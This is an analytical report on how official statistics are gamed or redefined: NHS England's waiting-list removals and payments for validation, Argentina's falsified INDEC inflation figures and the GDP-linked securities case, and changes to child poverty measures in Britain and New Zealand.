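Validation means checking the entries on a list and correcting or removing those that are wrong. Watson and Fisher distinguish technical checks, such as searching for duplicates, from administrative checks on whether patients still want treatment and clinical reviews of whether they still need it. *The NHS's Waiting List Purge*, a Trust the Evidence newsletter critical of the practice, reproduces a letter containing the question "Do you still need your appointment/procedure?" A patient who does not reply may go back to their GP after a clinical review. The newsletter objects that people who have moved house, read poorly or are mentally ill are the least likely to answer, though their need for treatment has not changed.

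In 2025 NHS England began to pay for this work by results. Hospitals received £33 for each clock stop above an agreed baseline. The payments came to £18.8 million between April and September 2025 and £32.5 million over the financial year, according to the ministers' answers that Andrew (2026), the Conservative health spokesman, compiled for the statistics regulator. HSJ's *NHSE pays three trusts £1m each to remove patients from waiting lists* reports that three hospital trusts earned more than £1 million each. (HSJ, the *Health Service Journal*, is the trade magazine for NHS managers.)

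Ministers told Parliament that the department held no central count of pathways removed through validation, even though NHS England was paying for each clock stop. At £33 each, £32.5 million would pay for about 986,000 clock stops. Trust the Evidence's *Waiting times* says the first six months' payments funded some 567,000 removals. But payments can't be converted directly into removals, because a clock stop can also reflect a treatment that the hospital had forgotten to record.

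Validation and unreported removals overlap but are not the same. If a hospital finds a finished case before the monthly deadline, it can report the case as a completed pathway, which raises the number that ministers cite as activity. If it finds the case later, the case becomes an unreported removal. So neither number shows the effect of validation alone. The nearest official estimate is that hospitals made around 250,000 more removals during a "validation sprint" from April to June 2025 than in the same period of 2024. BBC's *Hospital treatments failing to meet demand, say experts* cites internal documents that put the effect on the list in April and May at 100,000, enough to turn a rise into a fall.

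A payment for each clock stop also gives hospitals a reason to remove doubtful cases. National guidance requires a clinician's agreement before a patient goes back to the referrer, and a letter to both the patient and the GP. Ministers gave no figures on how often hospitals follow this guidance, how many people they wrongly removed or how many later returned to the list.

### How much of the fall do removals explain?

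Published estimates of how much unreported removals contributed to the fall in the waiting list range from about 15% to more than all of it, mostly because they measure different things. Smyth (2026), in *NHS: Waiting Lists*, a written answer to Parliament, reports that 21.8 million pathways left the list in the financial year 2025–26, with 18.6 million completed and 3.18 million removed without being reported. The list fell by about 312,000. Watson and Fisher found an average of 244,578 unreported removals a month over the previous two years, or 2.93 million a year.

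| Question about 2025–26 | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of departures were unreported? | 15% |
| What if there had been no unreported removals? | The list would have grown by about 2.9 million |
| What if they had stayed at the previous two years' average? | The list would have fallen by about 67,000 instead of 312,000 |

Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* reports that the department accepted that unreported removals made up 15% of the reduction. This seems to confuse their share of all removals with their share of the reduction. Even if unreported removals were 15% of all removals, they would not necessarily explain 15% of the fall in the waiting list, which also depends on how many patients joined it.

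Figures from several think tanks imply that the list would have grown without unreported removals. Watson and Fisher found that in May 2025 hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals, so the list should have grown. A Health Foundation study described in Healthcare Management's *Think tank* examined a programme that sent teams of specialists to twenty hospital trusts. At trusts outside the programme, for every 100 cases on the list, 276.6 joined, 236.2 were completed and 41.7 left for other reasons, a net fall of 1.3. Without the removals for other reasons, both sets of trusts would have had longer lists. The arithmetic is right, but no health service could have zero unreported removals, and many of these patients had received treatment.

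The third question is the fairest test of a claimed turnaround because it concerns what changed. The King's Fund, another health think tank, attributes the fall in the list between September 2024 and May 2025 to an increase in unreported removals. A Sky News analysis carried by Vibe 107.6, a local radio station, counted 4.6 million removals in Labour's first 18 months, up from 4.3 million in the previous 18. At the earlier rate, the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000, so the extra removals account for two-thirds of the fall. Sky nevertheless attributed only 17% of the list's "change in direction" to them and 83% to clinical activity. The 17% must be a share of a number much larger than 330,000, presumably all the additional departures from the list, most of which only kept pace with rising referrals.

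The department defended itself with a similar comparison, saying that over the latest twelve months the NHS had completed 55,000 more pathways a month, while removals had risen by only 13,500. This is good evidence that hospitals were doing more. But if referrals rise by nearly as much as completions, a small increase in removals can still determine whether the list grows or shrinks.

The effect was unusually large in March 2026. Evans writes that removals rose by almost 100,000 in a month, while the list fell by about 120,000. March had two more working days than February, which would normally add about 25,000 removals. The remaining increase of some 75,000 equals more than half of the fall. HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* similarly reports that experts attribute most of the month's improvement to a record number of removals.

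The removals may also have helped the NHS meet its 18-week target. NHS England's *“Huge moment” as the health service hits 18-week target* (2026) reports that 65.3% of those on the list had waited less than 18 weeks, just above the required 65%. The NHS would have missed the target if about 33,000 more people who had waited longer had stayed on the list. However, the national residual does not show how long the removed patients had waited, and if the extra removals had the same mix of waiting times as the rest of the list, they would not have changed the percentage.

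### NHS England's reply and the list since March

NHS England and ministers say that validation is routine, that earlier governments did it too, and that hospitals need accurate lists to decide whom to treat first. In HSJ, NHS England said validation had only a small effect and attributed the fall in the list to treating 2,300 more patients a day than a year before. When newspapers raised the subject again in March 2026, it called the criticism "completely misleading", according to LBC, and pointed out that unreported removals had dropped from 17% of the total before the pandemic to 14%.

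Those percentages are correct, and the monthly number was also higher then, averaging 281,000, so Labour did not invent the practice. But to judge whether removals produced the recent fall, the relevant comparison is with 2023 and 2024, when there were fewer removals. NHS England's finding that unreported removals resemble completed pathways doesn't settle the question either, because it describes the average removal over a year, and the extra removals in a sprint might be quite different.

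In March 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation let the figures keep their official accreditation but asked for more information on unreported removals, in its review *NHS England’s Referral to Treatment RTT*. NHS England responded in April with an explanation and began to publish the monthly residual, which outsiders had previously had to calculate. The Nuffield Trust welcomed this as a step towards transparency in *Consistent improvement needed after mixed progress during NHS ‘sprint’*, but called the statistics "far from straightforward to interpret". Replying to Andrew's complaint in the summer, the regulator agreed that the published figures still did not clearly separate treated patients from those removed without treatment, or show who had rejoined the list. NHS England planned to study the reasons for removals more closely in summer and autumn 2026.

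The list began to grow again in April. It stood at 7.28 million at the end of May and 7.37 million at the end of August (Turner, 2026, *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million*), which wiped out most of the previous year's fall. Waits of more than a year also rose, and by September's release there were 16,975 more than in March, according to RCS England, the surgeons' professional body. The rebound suggests that the March figure owed much to a temporary push, which included £120 million of extra funding for hospitals. It doesn't show that hospitals had removed the wrong people from the list, since a shortage of operations after the push would also have made the list grow. In November the Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) judged that NHS performance had stabilised under Labour but that the government was unlikely to achieve any of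 its goals for the service.

### A cleaner list, a changed rule and false entries

Removing a duplicate or a patient who has already had surgery makes the list more accurate. But if a hospital finds 5,000 such entries in March, removing them does not shorten anyone's wait. Its earlier figures were too high and need revising.

In February 2024 NHS England changed the rule, telling hospitals to stop including community services, which report their waits separately. In April the health secretary, Victoria Atkins, boasted of cutting waiting lists "for five months in a row". Smyth (2024), then in opposition, complained to the UK Statistics Authority that this ignored the change. The authority's chair, Chote, replied in *Letter from Sir Robert Chote to Karin Smyth MP* that the list had fallen by 36,198 in February and that the new rule accounted for "around 36,000". He concluded that this left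 a fall of about 198, so the data supported the claim, though Atkins should have been more open about the break in the series. But an estimate rounded to the nearest thousand can't establish a fall of 198, and the list could as easily have risen slightly in the fifth month. NHS England had handled the change well, announcing it, estimating its effect and marking the break with a dotted line, but Atkins didn't mention it.

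The veterans' hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, is the standard example of false entries. The US Department of Veterans Affairs wanted new patients to get an appointment within 14 days, and managers' performance reviews depended partly on waiting times. In 2014 a retired doctor, Sam Foote, alleged that staff were hiding the real waits and that patients had died while waiting. The department's inspector general reported that May that 1,700 veterans were waiting for a primary-care appointment without being on the official list. For a sample of 226 veterans, the hospital had recorded an average wait of 24 days for a first appointment, but investigators found it was 115. Staff sometimes entered the date of the next free appointment as the date the patient had wanted, which produced a recorded wait of zero. Eric Shinseki, the secretary of veterans affairs, resigned within days of the report.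 The inspector general later found that delays had harmed some patients but could not conclude that they had caused deaths.

No comparable evidence has emerged about the English removals of 2025 and 2026. A clerk who removes a patient knowing that they still need an operation would be falsifying the list, while one who removes a patient because a letter went unanswered may be mistaken. Both kinds of removal affect the national residual in the same way.

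English hospitals have falsified waiting lists before. *What's measured is what matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) examined the targets that the Labour government of the early 2000s imposed on the NHS and enforced with public ratings and the threat of dismissal for managers who failed. Reported performance improved dramatically, including on long waits for surgery, but Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming and falsification. The National Audit Office had found that nine trusts "inappropriately adjusted" their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some emergency departments left patients waiting in ambulances outside to delay the start of the four hours allowed for dealing with each arrival.

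Bevan and Hood found that nobody could say how much of the improvement was real, because the government had no systematic audit of the figures it used to reward and punish managers. They proposed stronger independent auditing and less predictable targets, so that managers would find it harder to work out which cases to adjust.

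## Argentina: the inflation index and the growth figure

In January 2007 Argentina's government took over the National Institute of Statistics and Censuses (INDEC), which calculates the country's inflation rate. Officials could now change the national figure directly, whereas English hospitals had shortened a waiting list by removing entries one at a time. For most of the next nine years, INDEC published inflation rates that few economists believed. Its growth figures later led to a court case in London over more than a billion euros, and in 2026 the government postponed an update of the price index that INDEC was about to publish.

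### How a price index is built

A consumer price index measures how the cost of a typical household's purchases changes. Statisticians build it in four steps.

1. They survey household spending to choose a basket of goods and services and to set the weights, which are each category's share of spending.
2. Every month, price collectors record the prices of the same items in a sample of shops. INDEC now gathers 500,000 prices a month from more than 24,500 outlets, according to La Gaceta's *Indec*.
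3. Statisticians average the price changes within each category, such as dairy products.
4. They combine the categories according to their weights. If w is a category's weight and I its price index, the overall index is the sum of w × I over all categories. Food with a weight of 27% adds 2.7 points to inflation when it rises by 10%.

Officials can interfere at any of these steps. They can interfere with the rule by dropping the products whose prices rise fastest or by keeping an old set of weights. They can game the index by finding out which shops are in the sample and pressing them to hold down the prices that collectors will record. They can also falsify the index by changing the total after everyone else has finished, which needs the cooperation of very few people.

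### The takeover of INDEC

*Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) describes how inflation became a political problem in 2006, when it passed 12% a year and neither subsidies nor price controls brought it down. In January 2007 the government took direct control of INDEC and dismissed the people responsible for computing and publishing the index, including Graciela Bevacqua, who ran it. Officials had already tried to identify the shops in INDEC's sample, according to a timeline in *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021).

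In 2008 INDEC also introduced a new version of the index with a shorter list of products. Critics objected to the new basket, but the gap between official and perceived inflation had opened before then. During 2007 the official annual rate stayed below 9.7%, while the rate people expected in surveys reached 30% by the end of the year. Expectations are a poor measure of actual inflation, since people who distrust the official figure may guess too high.

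INDEC's own figures are better evidence. Statisticians calculate economic growth by removing inflation with the GDP deflator, a price index that covers the whole economy. Argentina's deflator and consumer price index rose together until 2006, but from 2007 the deflator rose much faster. Cavallo suggests that INDEC could not use the low consumer inflation figure to calculate growth, because it would have implied growth of over 10% for several years, which nobody would have believed. Journalists rarely report the deflator, so admitting higher inflation in it did the government little harm.

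### Cavallo's test with supermarket prices

In March 2008 Cavallo started a website, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), which applied the methods INDEC had used before the takeover to prices from supermarket websites. For a larger test, software recorded the price of every product every day from October 2007 to March 2011 on the website of a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries. The average supermarket had about 20,000 products.

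He averaged the price changes within each category and combined the categories using the official weights, except for Venezuela, where he used a simple average because he could not match the products to the official categories. He then compared the result with the same part of the official index, which covers food, drink and household goods.

| Country | Average annual inflation online | Official figure for the same categories |
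|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

In Colombia, both measures fell from about 8% in late 2008 to about 3% a year later. They matched less closely in Brazil, where the supermarket had only 15% of the market and its prices came from a city with 17% of the weight in the national index, but the main trend was the same.

These four countries served as controls. If online supermarket prices generally overstated inflation, they would have done so in Chile and Colombia too. In Argentina, the online index more than doubled over three and a half years, while the official one rose by 35%.

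To check whether the Argentine supermarket was unusual, Cavallo looked at a second one, a small online shop with wealthy customers, and again found inflation far above the official rate. Price controls would not explain the gap either. Prices of the 597 products that were controlled at some point also rose much faster than the official index, because shops made up for the delay once the controls ended. Cavallo also copied, item by item, the official basket of basic foods used to measure extreme poverty. By March 2011 its cost had risen by 91% online and by 31% according to INDEC. When farmers blocked roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the online cost of this basket jumped, but the official cost barely moved.

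The online and official rates in Argentina nevertheless rose and fell together, and their monthly movements matched more closely than in any of the other countries. Cavallo inferred from this that INDEC was collecting real prices but reporting only a fraction of the inflation they showed. An index built from one-third of online inflation closely resembles the official series. The fraction probably varied, since the official rate of 8.38% is 42% of the online rate of 20.14%, and he left open how officials had reduced the figure. His explanation is plausible because many employees handle the individual prices, whereas only a handful see the final total. If he is right, the rule for calculating the index mattered little, because officials could shrink the final figure without changing the basket or the formula.

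The products in the test made up just under half of Argentina's consumer index, so it did not directly cover rents, fares or medical bills. It still gives strong evidence that the part it covered was falsified, and other statistics depended on that part. Using online food prices, Cavallo estimated the poverty rate at 25.9%, compared with an official 9.9%. He also estimated economic growth for the year to March 2011 at 0.5%, compared with an official 10%, though he meant his figure as a lower bound.

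### Fines, censure and repair

Several provinces published their own inflation rates, which were inconsistent with INDEC's. In February 2011 the government began fining economists 500,000 pesos each (then about $125,000) for publishing independent estimates, and threatened them with prison if they continued. Most of them stopped. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then announced an average of the private estimates every month. Seven provinces, all dependent on federal tax money, said they would stop publishing their own inflation rates. Yet the government raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, much closer to Cavallo's inflation rate than to its own.

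Low official inflation reduced what the government owed on bonds linked to the index. It also helped the government keep tax revenue it would otherwise have had to share with the provinces. Cavallo thought these gains were too small to explain the policy. He wrote that officials more likely wanted to hide a rise in inflation they thought was temporary, and then found it harder each year to admit the truth.

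The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires accurate data from its members. *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (Picken, 2023), a High Court judgment in London, describes how the IMF pressed Argentina over both its inflation and growth data. The IMF demanded corrections in June 2011, issued a statement of concern in September 2012, and censured Argentina on 1 February 2013, the first declaration of censure in the IMF's history. If Argentina did nothing, it could lose access to IMF loans.

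The official inflation rate rose as soon as INDEC introduced a new national index in early 2014. President Mauricio Macri's government, which took office in December 2015, suspended publication while INDEC rebuilt the index. Meanwhile, INDEC referred users to figures from the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis. INDEC resumed publication in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November. INDEC advised people to treat its figures for 2007 to 2015 with reservations, but it did not produce a corrected series for those years.

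### Securities that paid if growth was high enough

Argentina had defaulted on its debts in 2001. In 2005 and 2010 it exchanged old bonds for new ones worth far less, and added a sweetener for creditors who thought its growth forecasts too pessimistic. Under these GDP-linked securities, Argentina would make an extra payment for any year in which it met three conditions:

- Real GDP was above the figure for that year in a table in the contract.
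- Real GDP had grown faster than the table's figures.
- Total payments stayed below a cap of 48% of the securities' face value.

The holders would then share 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeded the table.

Real GDP values each year's output at the prices of one base year, so that inflation does not count as growth. Statisticians update the base year from time to time because an economy's products and relative prices change, and they usually bring in new data and wider coverage when they do. When Argentina issued the securities, its base year was 1993. INDEC moved it to 2004 in March 2014.

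The new base raised the measured size of the economy but lowered its growth in some years. Growth in 2008, for example, was 6.76% in 1993 prices but 3.10% in 2004 prices, according to Popplewell (2024) in the appeal over these securities, *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*. For 2013, INDEC reported growth of 2.93% in 2004 prices, while an expert for the holders later estimated 4.91% in 1993 prices. The contract required growth above 3.22% for that year.

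Argentina announced in December 2014 that it would pay nothing for 2013. Four investment funds sued in London in 2019. The case depended on a clause that adjusted the table when the base year changed. The clause multiplied each year's figure in the table by GDP for "such Reference Year" in the new prices, divided by GDP for the same year in 1993 prices.

Argentina wanted to calculate the fraction once, for 2012, and apply it to every later year. That would rescale all the figures equally and leave the growth requirement at 3.22%. The holders calculated a new fraction every year.

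| For 2013 | Argentina's reading | Holders' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Growth required | 3.22% | 1.26% |
| Growth in 2004 prices | 2.93% | 2.93% |
| Payment due | None | About €1.33 billion |

Write b for the growth in the original table, o for actual growth in the old prices, and n for actual growth in the new prices. On the holders' reading, the growth required becomes

(1 + b)(1 + n)/(1 + o) − 1

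Actual growth n exceeds this only if (1 + b)/(1 + o) is less than 1, that is, if o is greater than b. The new growth rate cancels out, so however often INDEC changed its base year, payment would depend on whether growth measured in 1993 prices had exceeded the rate in the table.

Picken ruled for the holders in April 2023 and awarded the four funds €643 million, out of about €1.33 billion due to all holders. Argentina had to deposit about €310 million before it could appeal, as Mondaq's *Cry for Argentina* (2024) reports. It lost the appeal in June 2024, when the bill stood at €1.56 billion, according to Reuters' *Argentina loses appeal to overturn $1.7 bln bill in UK securities case* (2024). In October the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei officials rage at opponents as UK court rules against Argentina* (2024). But in New York,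 a judge dismissed part of a similar lawsuit in September 2025, as Argentina's lawyers announced in Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Obtains Dismissal of Claims for Argentina in Litigation Over GDP-Linked Securities* (2025).

### Did Argentina change the base year to avoid paying?

The holders also accused Argentina of producing the 2014 figures in bad faith. Picken did not rule on that claim because the holders had already won on the wording of the contract.

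The timing suited the government. INDEC had published the first three quarters of 2013 in 1993 prices and had the data for the fourth. Popplewell notes that Argentina would have owed the payment if INDEC had finished the year in those prices and switched in 2014. The economy ministry had budgeted for it.

But the IMF had been demanding a 2004 base year since 2011, because it suspected that the old series overstated GDP. In December 2013 its managing director proposed the end of March 2014 as the deadline for the first revised figures, following Argentina's own schedule, and INDEC published them on 27 March. The international standard is to change the base year at least every ten years, and Argentina had kept the old one for about twenty. The new base also made the government's growth record look worse. So there was a good statistical case for the change, and the government also had a large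 financial interest in its timing.

### Writing a fixed rule into a contract

A contract can protect its parties from a change of definition while leaving statisticians free to make one. INDEC could publish any headline growth rate it liked if it also kept the old series for calculating payments. Popplewell found that economists had discussed this solution when GDP-linked securities were new. In 2004 the White House Council of Economic Advisers suggested that governments keep a separate series by the old method until the contracts ended. Another proposal that year was to base each payment on GDP as estimated on a set date and ignore later revisions. Similarly, some British government bonds remain linked to the Retail Prices Index, although the government now prefers a different measure of inflation.

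Argentina argued that no sensible investor would tie a security to the economy of 1993 for thirty years, and that no statistical office had ever kept an outdated base year going. It added that it might have to pay during a recession. Its expert gave an example in which GDP fell by 10% in the new prices but grew by 3.3% in the old ones, a gap almost four times as large as any recorded since 1950. Popplewell nevertheless accepted that an old base year drifts further from the real economy over time, and that Argentina's version was in some respects preferable. He ruled against Argentina because the contract clearly said something else. Investors also had good reason to want the clause as written, since Argentina controlled when the base year changed. Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the debt restructuring as finance secretary, said publicly in 2014 that the securities should pay.

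An obligation to keep the old series is of little use if the data needed to calculate it are lost. Argentina told the court that it had destroyed the data it would need to estimate GDP for the whole of 2013 in 1993 prices. The holders' expert estimated the missing figures from INDEC's monthly index of economic activity, which had closely tracked GDP in earlier years, and Picken accepted the result.

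### The update postponed in 2026

Marco Lavagna, who had run INDEC since December 2019, resigned on 2 February 2026, eight days before INDEC was due to publish its first inflation figure using an updated basket. Within hours of his resignation, Luis Caputo, the economy minister, confirmed that the government had postponed the update indefinitely (MercoPress, *Argentina's stats chief quits as Milei's government freezes inflation index overhaul*, 2026).

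Caputo linked the two events. He told a radio station that Lavagna had wanted to introduce the index immediately, while he and President Javier Milei had always wanted to wait until inflation was firmly under control. He called the departure a "mutual agreement". Lavagna gave no reason in his farewell letter. Union sources at INDEC blamed frozen pay, according to Infobae's *Renunció Marco Lavagna a la conducción del Indec* (2026), and the head of the price index had already left in August 2025. Pay may have contributed, but Caputo's account leaves little doubt that the two men disagreed about when to introduce the index.

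The existing weights come from a 2004 spending survey, and the new ones from one conducted in 2017–18. DIB's *Renunció Marco Lavagna al frente del Indec* lists the main changes.

| Category | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Food and drink | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| Housing, water and energy | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Transport | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| Clothing and footwear | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Communications | 2.8% | 5.1% |

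If housing, water and energy prices rise by 8% in a month and everything else by 2%, inflation is 2.6% with the old weights and 2.9% with the new ones. If food prices rise by 5% and everything else by 2%, inflation is 2.8% with the old weights and 2.7% with the new ones. These examples show only the direction of the effect, because actual weights shift as relative prices change. The old basket understates inflation when utility bills and fares rise fastest, as they often have since the government cut subsidies. It can overstate inflation when food prices rise fastest, and food drove much of the rise in inflation in late 2025.

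A government that expects a new index to show higher inflation can gain by keeping the old one, like the EU treasuries that refused to count unpaid bills as public debt. Such a delay is harder to detect than a change of definition because the published series has no break and passes the usual test of comparing two dates by the same definition. But households no longer spend their money as they did in 2004, so a consistent series can give the wrong inflation rate for what they buy now.

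The government's reason was that a new index would provoke political speculation about whether inflation had really fallen. This concern was reasonable, because officials had recently falsified the index and any change while inflation was falling would have confused comparisons. But Caputo also said that the new index made "virtually no difference". If so, publishing it would have done him little harm. The update was also among Argentina's technical commitments to the IMF, and the 2026 budget assumed inflation of 10.1%, about half of what private forecasters expected.

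By July, prices had risen 19.3% since the start of the year, even with the old basket. Jueguen (2026), in *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja y fue de 2,1%*, reports a monthly rate of 2.1%, well below the figure from the city of Buenos Aires. The city's index covers different households, so the difference can't be attributed to INDEC's old weights alone. INDEC's workers complained in August that the update had been blocked for 184 days, according to El Ancasti's *Trabajadores del INDEC cuestionan al Gobierno por frenar el nuevo cálculo*.

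In September Milei disputed INDEC's figures on economic activity, which revived fears for the agency's independence (Política Argentina, *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía*, 2026). His spokesman, Adrián Ravier, then conceded that INDEC's methods needed updating but ruled out any change because an election year was approaching, according to Ámbito's *INDEC*. That is a weaker reason than Caputo's, because it is unrelated to whether inflation is under control. INDEC could avoid a disputed switch by keeping the old index as the headline figure and publishing the new one beside it, which would also show whether Caputo was right about the difference between them.

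## Child poverty in Britain and New Zealand: contested and defensible changes

In Argentina, ministers blocked an update that their statisticians had prepared. In Britain, ministers and statisticians have each changed how the country judges child poverty. In 2015–16 ministers replaced legal targets for family income with measures of worklessness and school results. In 2026 statisticians kept the income measures but replaced survey answers about benefits with official records, which lowered the count for 2023–24 by more than 400,000 children. New Zealand also revised its index of hardship in 2026.

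### The income measures and the 2010 targets

The main British measure is relative low income, which counts a household as poor if its income is below 60% of the median. Statisticians first adjust incomes for household size, and they publish results both before and after subtracting housing costs. A second measure, absolute low income, uses a line fixed in one base year and raised only for inflation.

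The *Child Poverty Act 2010* set four targets for the financial year beginning in April 2020, all using income before housing costs.

| Measure | Who counts as poor | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Relative low income | Below 60% of that year's median | Under 10% of children |
| Low income and material deprivation | Below 70% of the median and going without essentials | Under 5% |
| Absolute low income | Below 60% of the 2010–11 median, adjusted for inflation | Under 5% |
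| Persistent poverty | Below 60% of the median in at least three of four years | For ministers to set before 2015 |

### Ministers drop the targets, 2015–16

On 25 June 2015 the Department for Work and Pensions published child poverty figures that showed little progress. In the Commons that day, the opposition asked whether the work and pensions secretary, Iain Duncan Smith, was planning a "statistical redefinition" (*Thursday 25th June 2015*, 2015, on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary debates). Six days later Duncan Smith announced that he would replace the measure. Labour's Stephen Timms replied that the Conservatives had promised to work to eliminate child poverty and were changing the definition instead (Parallel Parliament, *Child Poverty*, 2015).

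Duncan Smith objected that relative poverty can fall when nobody is better off. Suppose the median income is £500 a week, which puts the poverty line at £300, and a family lives on £290 in benefits. If wages fall in a recession and the median drops to £480, the line drops to £288, and the family no longer counts as poor even though its income is still £290. According to DWP's *Government to strengthen child poverty measure* (2015), the number of poor children had just fallen significantly as the economy shrank, with little change in their lives.

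He also argued that the targets rewarded small transfers to the wrong people. An extra £10 a week would lift a family on £290 over the £300 line, while an extra £100 a week for a family on £150 would leave the count unchanged. *Child Poverty 2020* (2016), from the Centre for Social Justice, a think tank Duncan Smith founded, blames the 60% line for expensive policies that "nudge households over" it and ignore the root causes of poverty.

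Both objections are correct, but neither justified scrapping all four targets. The absolute measure already dealt with the recession problem, because its line would have stayed at £300 and the family would still have counted as poor. Any threshold creates an incentive to focus on people just below it, as with pupils near a cut score. DWP could have addressed this by giving more prominence to the families furthest below the line, since it already published counts for a 50% line.

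The new measures had a larger gap, which was poverty in working families. Under the *Welfare Reform and Work Act 2016*, ministers must report on children in workless households and on pupils' results at about age 16, in England only. In Parallel Parliament's *Welfare Reform and Work Bill Debate* (2016), Lord Freud, a welfare minister, argued that the evidence pointed to these two causes and that extra measures would dilute the effort. But most poor children have a parent in work, so a government could end worklessness without helping their families. The British charity Child Poverty Action Group puts the share of poor children with a working parent at 72% for 2024–25 in *New data shows 4 million children poverty*.

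The government was also about to miss its child poverty targets. Alan Milburn, who chaired the official Child Poverty and Social Mobility Commission, said in its *Response to government child poverty statement* that they would be missed "by a country mile". He had favoured a more rounded measure than the old one, and he welcomed the new reporting duties.

On 25 January 2016, the House of Lords voted 290 to 198 for an amendment by the Bishop of Durham, Paul Butler, to save the income figures (Church in Parliament, *Welfare Reform Bill*, 2016). Ministers asked the Commons to reject it (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 23rd February 2016*, 2016), but within a week they offered their own amendment guaranteeing that the figures would be published.

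The final *Welfare Reform and Work Act 2016* therefore requires the government to publish the percentage of children below each of the four income measures every year, although it removed the targets. In *A win for campaigners on child poverty measures*, Alison Garnham, who ran the Child Poverty Action Group, reasonably counted the outcome as a win, because anyone could still track child poverty by the old definition.

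### Benefit records replace survey answers, 2026

The poverty figures come from the Family Resources Survey, which reached 16,299 households in 2024–25. Interviewers ask people which benefits they receive, and many leave some out. *What better benefits data means for poverty in the UK*, by the anti-poverty charity Joseph Rowntree Foundation, suggests that stigma makes some people reluctant to tell an interviewer about their benefits. Poor households get more of their income from benefits, so these omissions make them look poorer than they are.

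DWP's *Family Resources Survey Transformation* (2026) sets out the new method.

1. Software matches each adult in the survey to a National Insurance number by name, postcode and date of birth. Staff check the doubtful matches and reject any they are unsure of.
2. Analysts look up whether that person had a live claim for each main benefit or tax credit on the day of the interview.
3. They replace the person's answer with the amount in the records, net of deductions. One jobseeker entitled to £77.00 a week, for example, actually received £59.66.
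4. For the 5% or so of adults without a match, and for a few minor benefits, they keep the survey answers.

The records do not yet include tax data on earnings, which DWP plans to add later. Nor do they close the whole gap.

| Year | Benefits paid | Survey answers alone | Survey with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | £234.6bn | £194.9bn | £214.7bn |
| 2022–23 | £243.1bn | £197.5bn | £216.1bn |
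| 2023–24 | £274.5bn | £220.7bn | £245.6bn |

Linking recovered between two-fifths and half of the missing money. Most of the rest is missing because people on benefits are less likely to take part in the survey, and correcting participants' answers can't fix that.

The new method raises the incomes of the poor by more than it raises the poverty line. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute that also checks the data for DWP, found that in 2023–24 the method raised median income by 2.9% and income at the 10th percentile by 9.8%. Across three years, it lowered measured poverty by an average of 2 percentage points for children, 3 for pensioners and 1 for working-age adults.

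The revision to child poverty grew between 2021–22 and 2023–24. For 2021–22, DWP lowered its count of children in poverty after housing costs from 4,224,793 to 3,950,355, about 274,000 fewer. For 2023–24, it lowered the count from 4.5 million to 4.0 million. Alex Clegg of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank on living standards, puts the 2023–24 change at 2.8 percentage points in *A clearer picture of household incomes* (2026). With roughly 15 million children in the country, that is a little over 400,000, so the commonly quoted "half a million" partly reflects rounding.

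DWP and the IFS both describe the trends as much the same under either method, which is fair for the population as a whole but less so for children. Between 2021–22 and 2023–24, the number of poor children rose by at least 225,000 under the old method and by at most 100,000 under the new one.

### Comparing figures across the break

Under DWP's rule in *Households Below Average Income* (2026), comparisons across the break leave out the jump and add the changes before and after it, using 2021–22 as the overlap year.

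| Children in relative poverty after housing costs | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 3,597,742 | – |
| 2021–22 | 4,224,793 | 3,950,355 |
| 2024–25 | – | 4,026,597 |

Under the rule, the rise since 2010–11 is about 700,000 children (627,051 plus 76,242). Subtracting the first figure from the last would give 429,000.

Joining the series at 2023–24 instead would give a rise of at least 800,000. DWP had promised to extend the recomputed series back to 2018–19 by 30 June 2026. Five days before that deadline, it withdrew the update because final checks had found a problem with the data. *Households Below Average Income (HBAI) statistics* now gives March 2027 as the date. DWP is unlikely to extend the series much further back, since until 2018 it needed people's consent to link their records and could match only about half of them.

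Steve Ellerd-Elliott, DWP's chief statistician, had cited that longer series when he told the regulator that the figures should keep their official accreditation (Ellerd-Elliott, in *Family Resources Survey transformation*). Statisticians in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were more cautious about their own figures, which come from smaller samples, and asked to label them as still in development.

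DWP also moved the base year for absolute poverty from 2010–11 to 2024–25, using a clause in the 2016 Act that allows a later year. Incomes had grown since 2010–11, so the new poverty line is higher. The 2023–24 figure for absolute child poverty after housing costs went from 23% to 30%, even though using the benefit records alone would have lowered it.

### New Zealand's hardship index

New Zealand measures material hardship by counting the essentials that a household goes without. Its government must by law set targets for reducing child poverty, and it aims to halve child poverty by 2028. In January 2026 Stats NZ (2026), the national statistics office, announced a new index, MH-18, to replace the old DEP-17. The minimum score for a household to count as in hardship changed from six out of 17 to seven out of 18.

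The new threshold is higher, at 39% of the items instead of 35%, but the items have also changed, so the national rate could rise or fall. According to the Child Poverty Action Group in New Zealand, which is separate from the British charity, the new index adds questions about digital access and bedding and drops one about visiting local places such as shops. If nothing else changed, a household that scored six on the retained questions would stay in hardship only if it also lacked at least one of the two new items. A household that scored five on them would join the count if it lacked both.

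Stats NZ adjusted the index to keep its figures comparable over time. In 2024 it had replaced the survey behind them with one that used different technology and questions, and people may answer a redesigned questionnaire differently even if their lives are the same. In that case, adjusting the index can keep the meaning of "hardship" steadier than leaving it unchanged. The adjustment has worked if both versions of the index put about the same share of households in hardship when they measure the same population.

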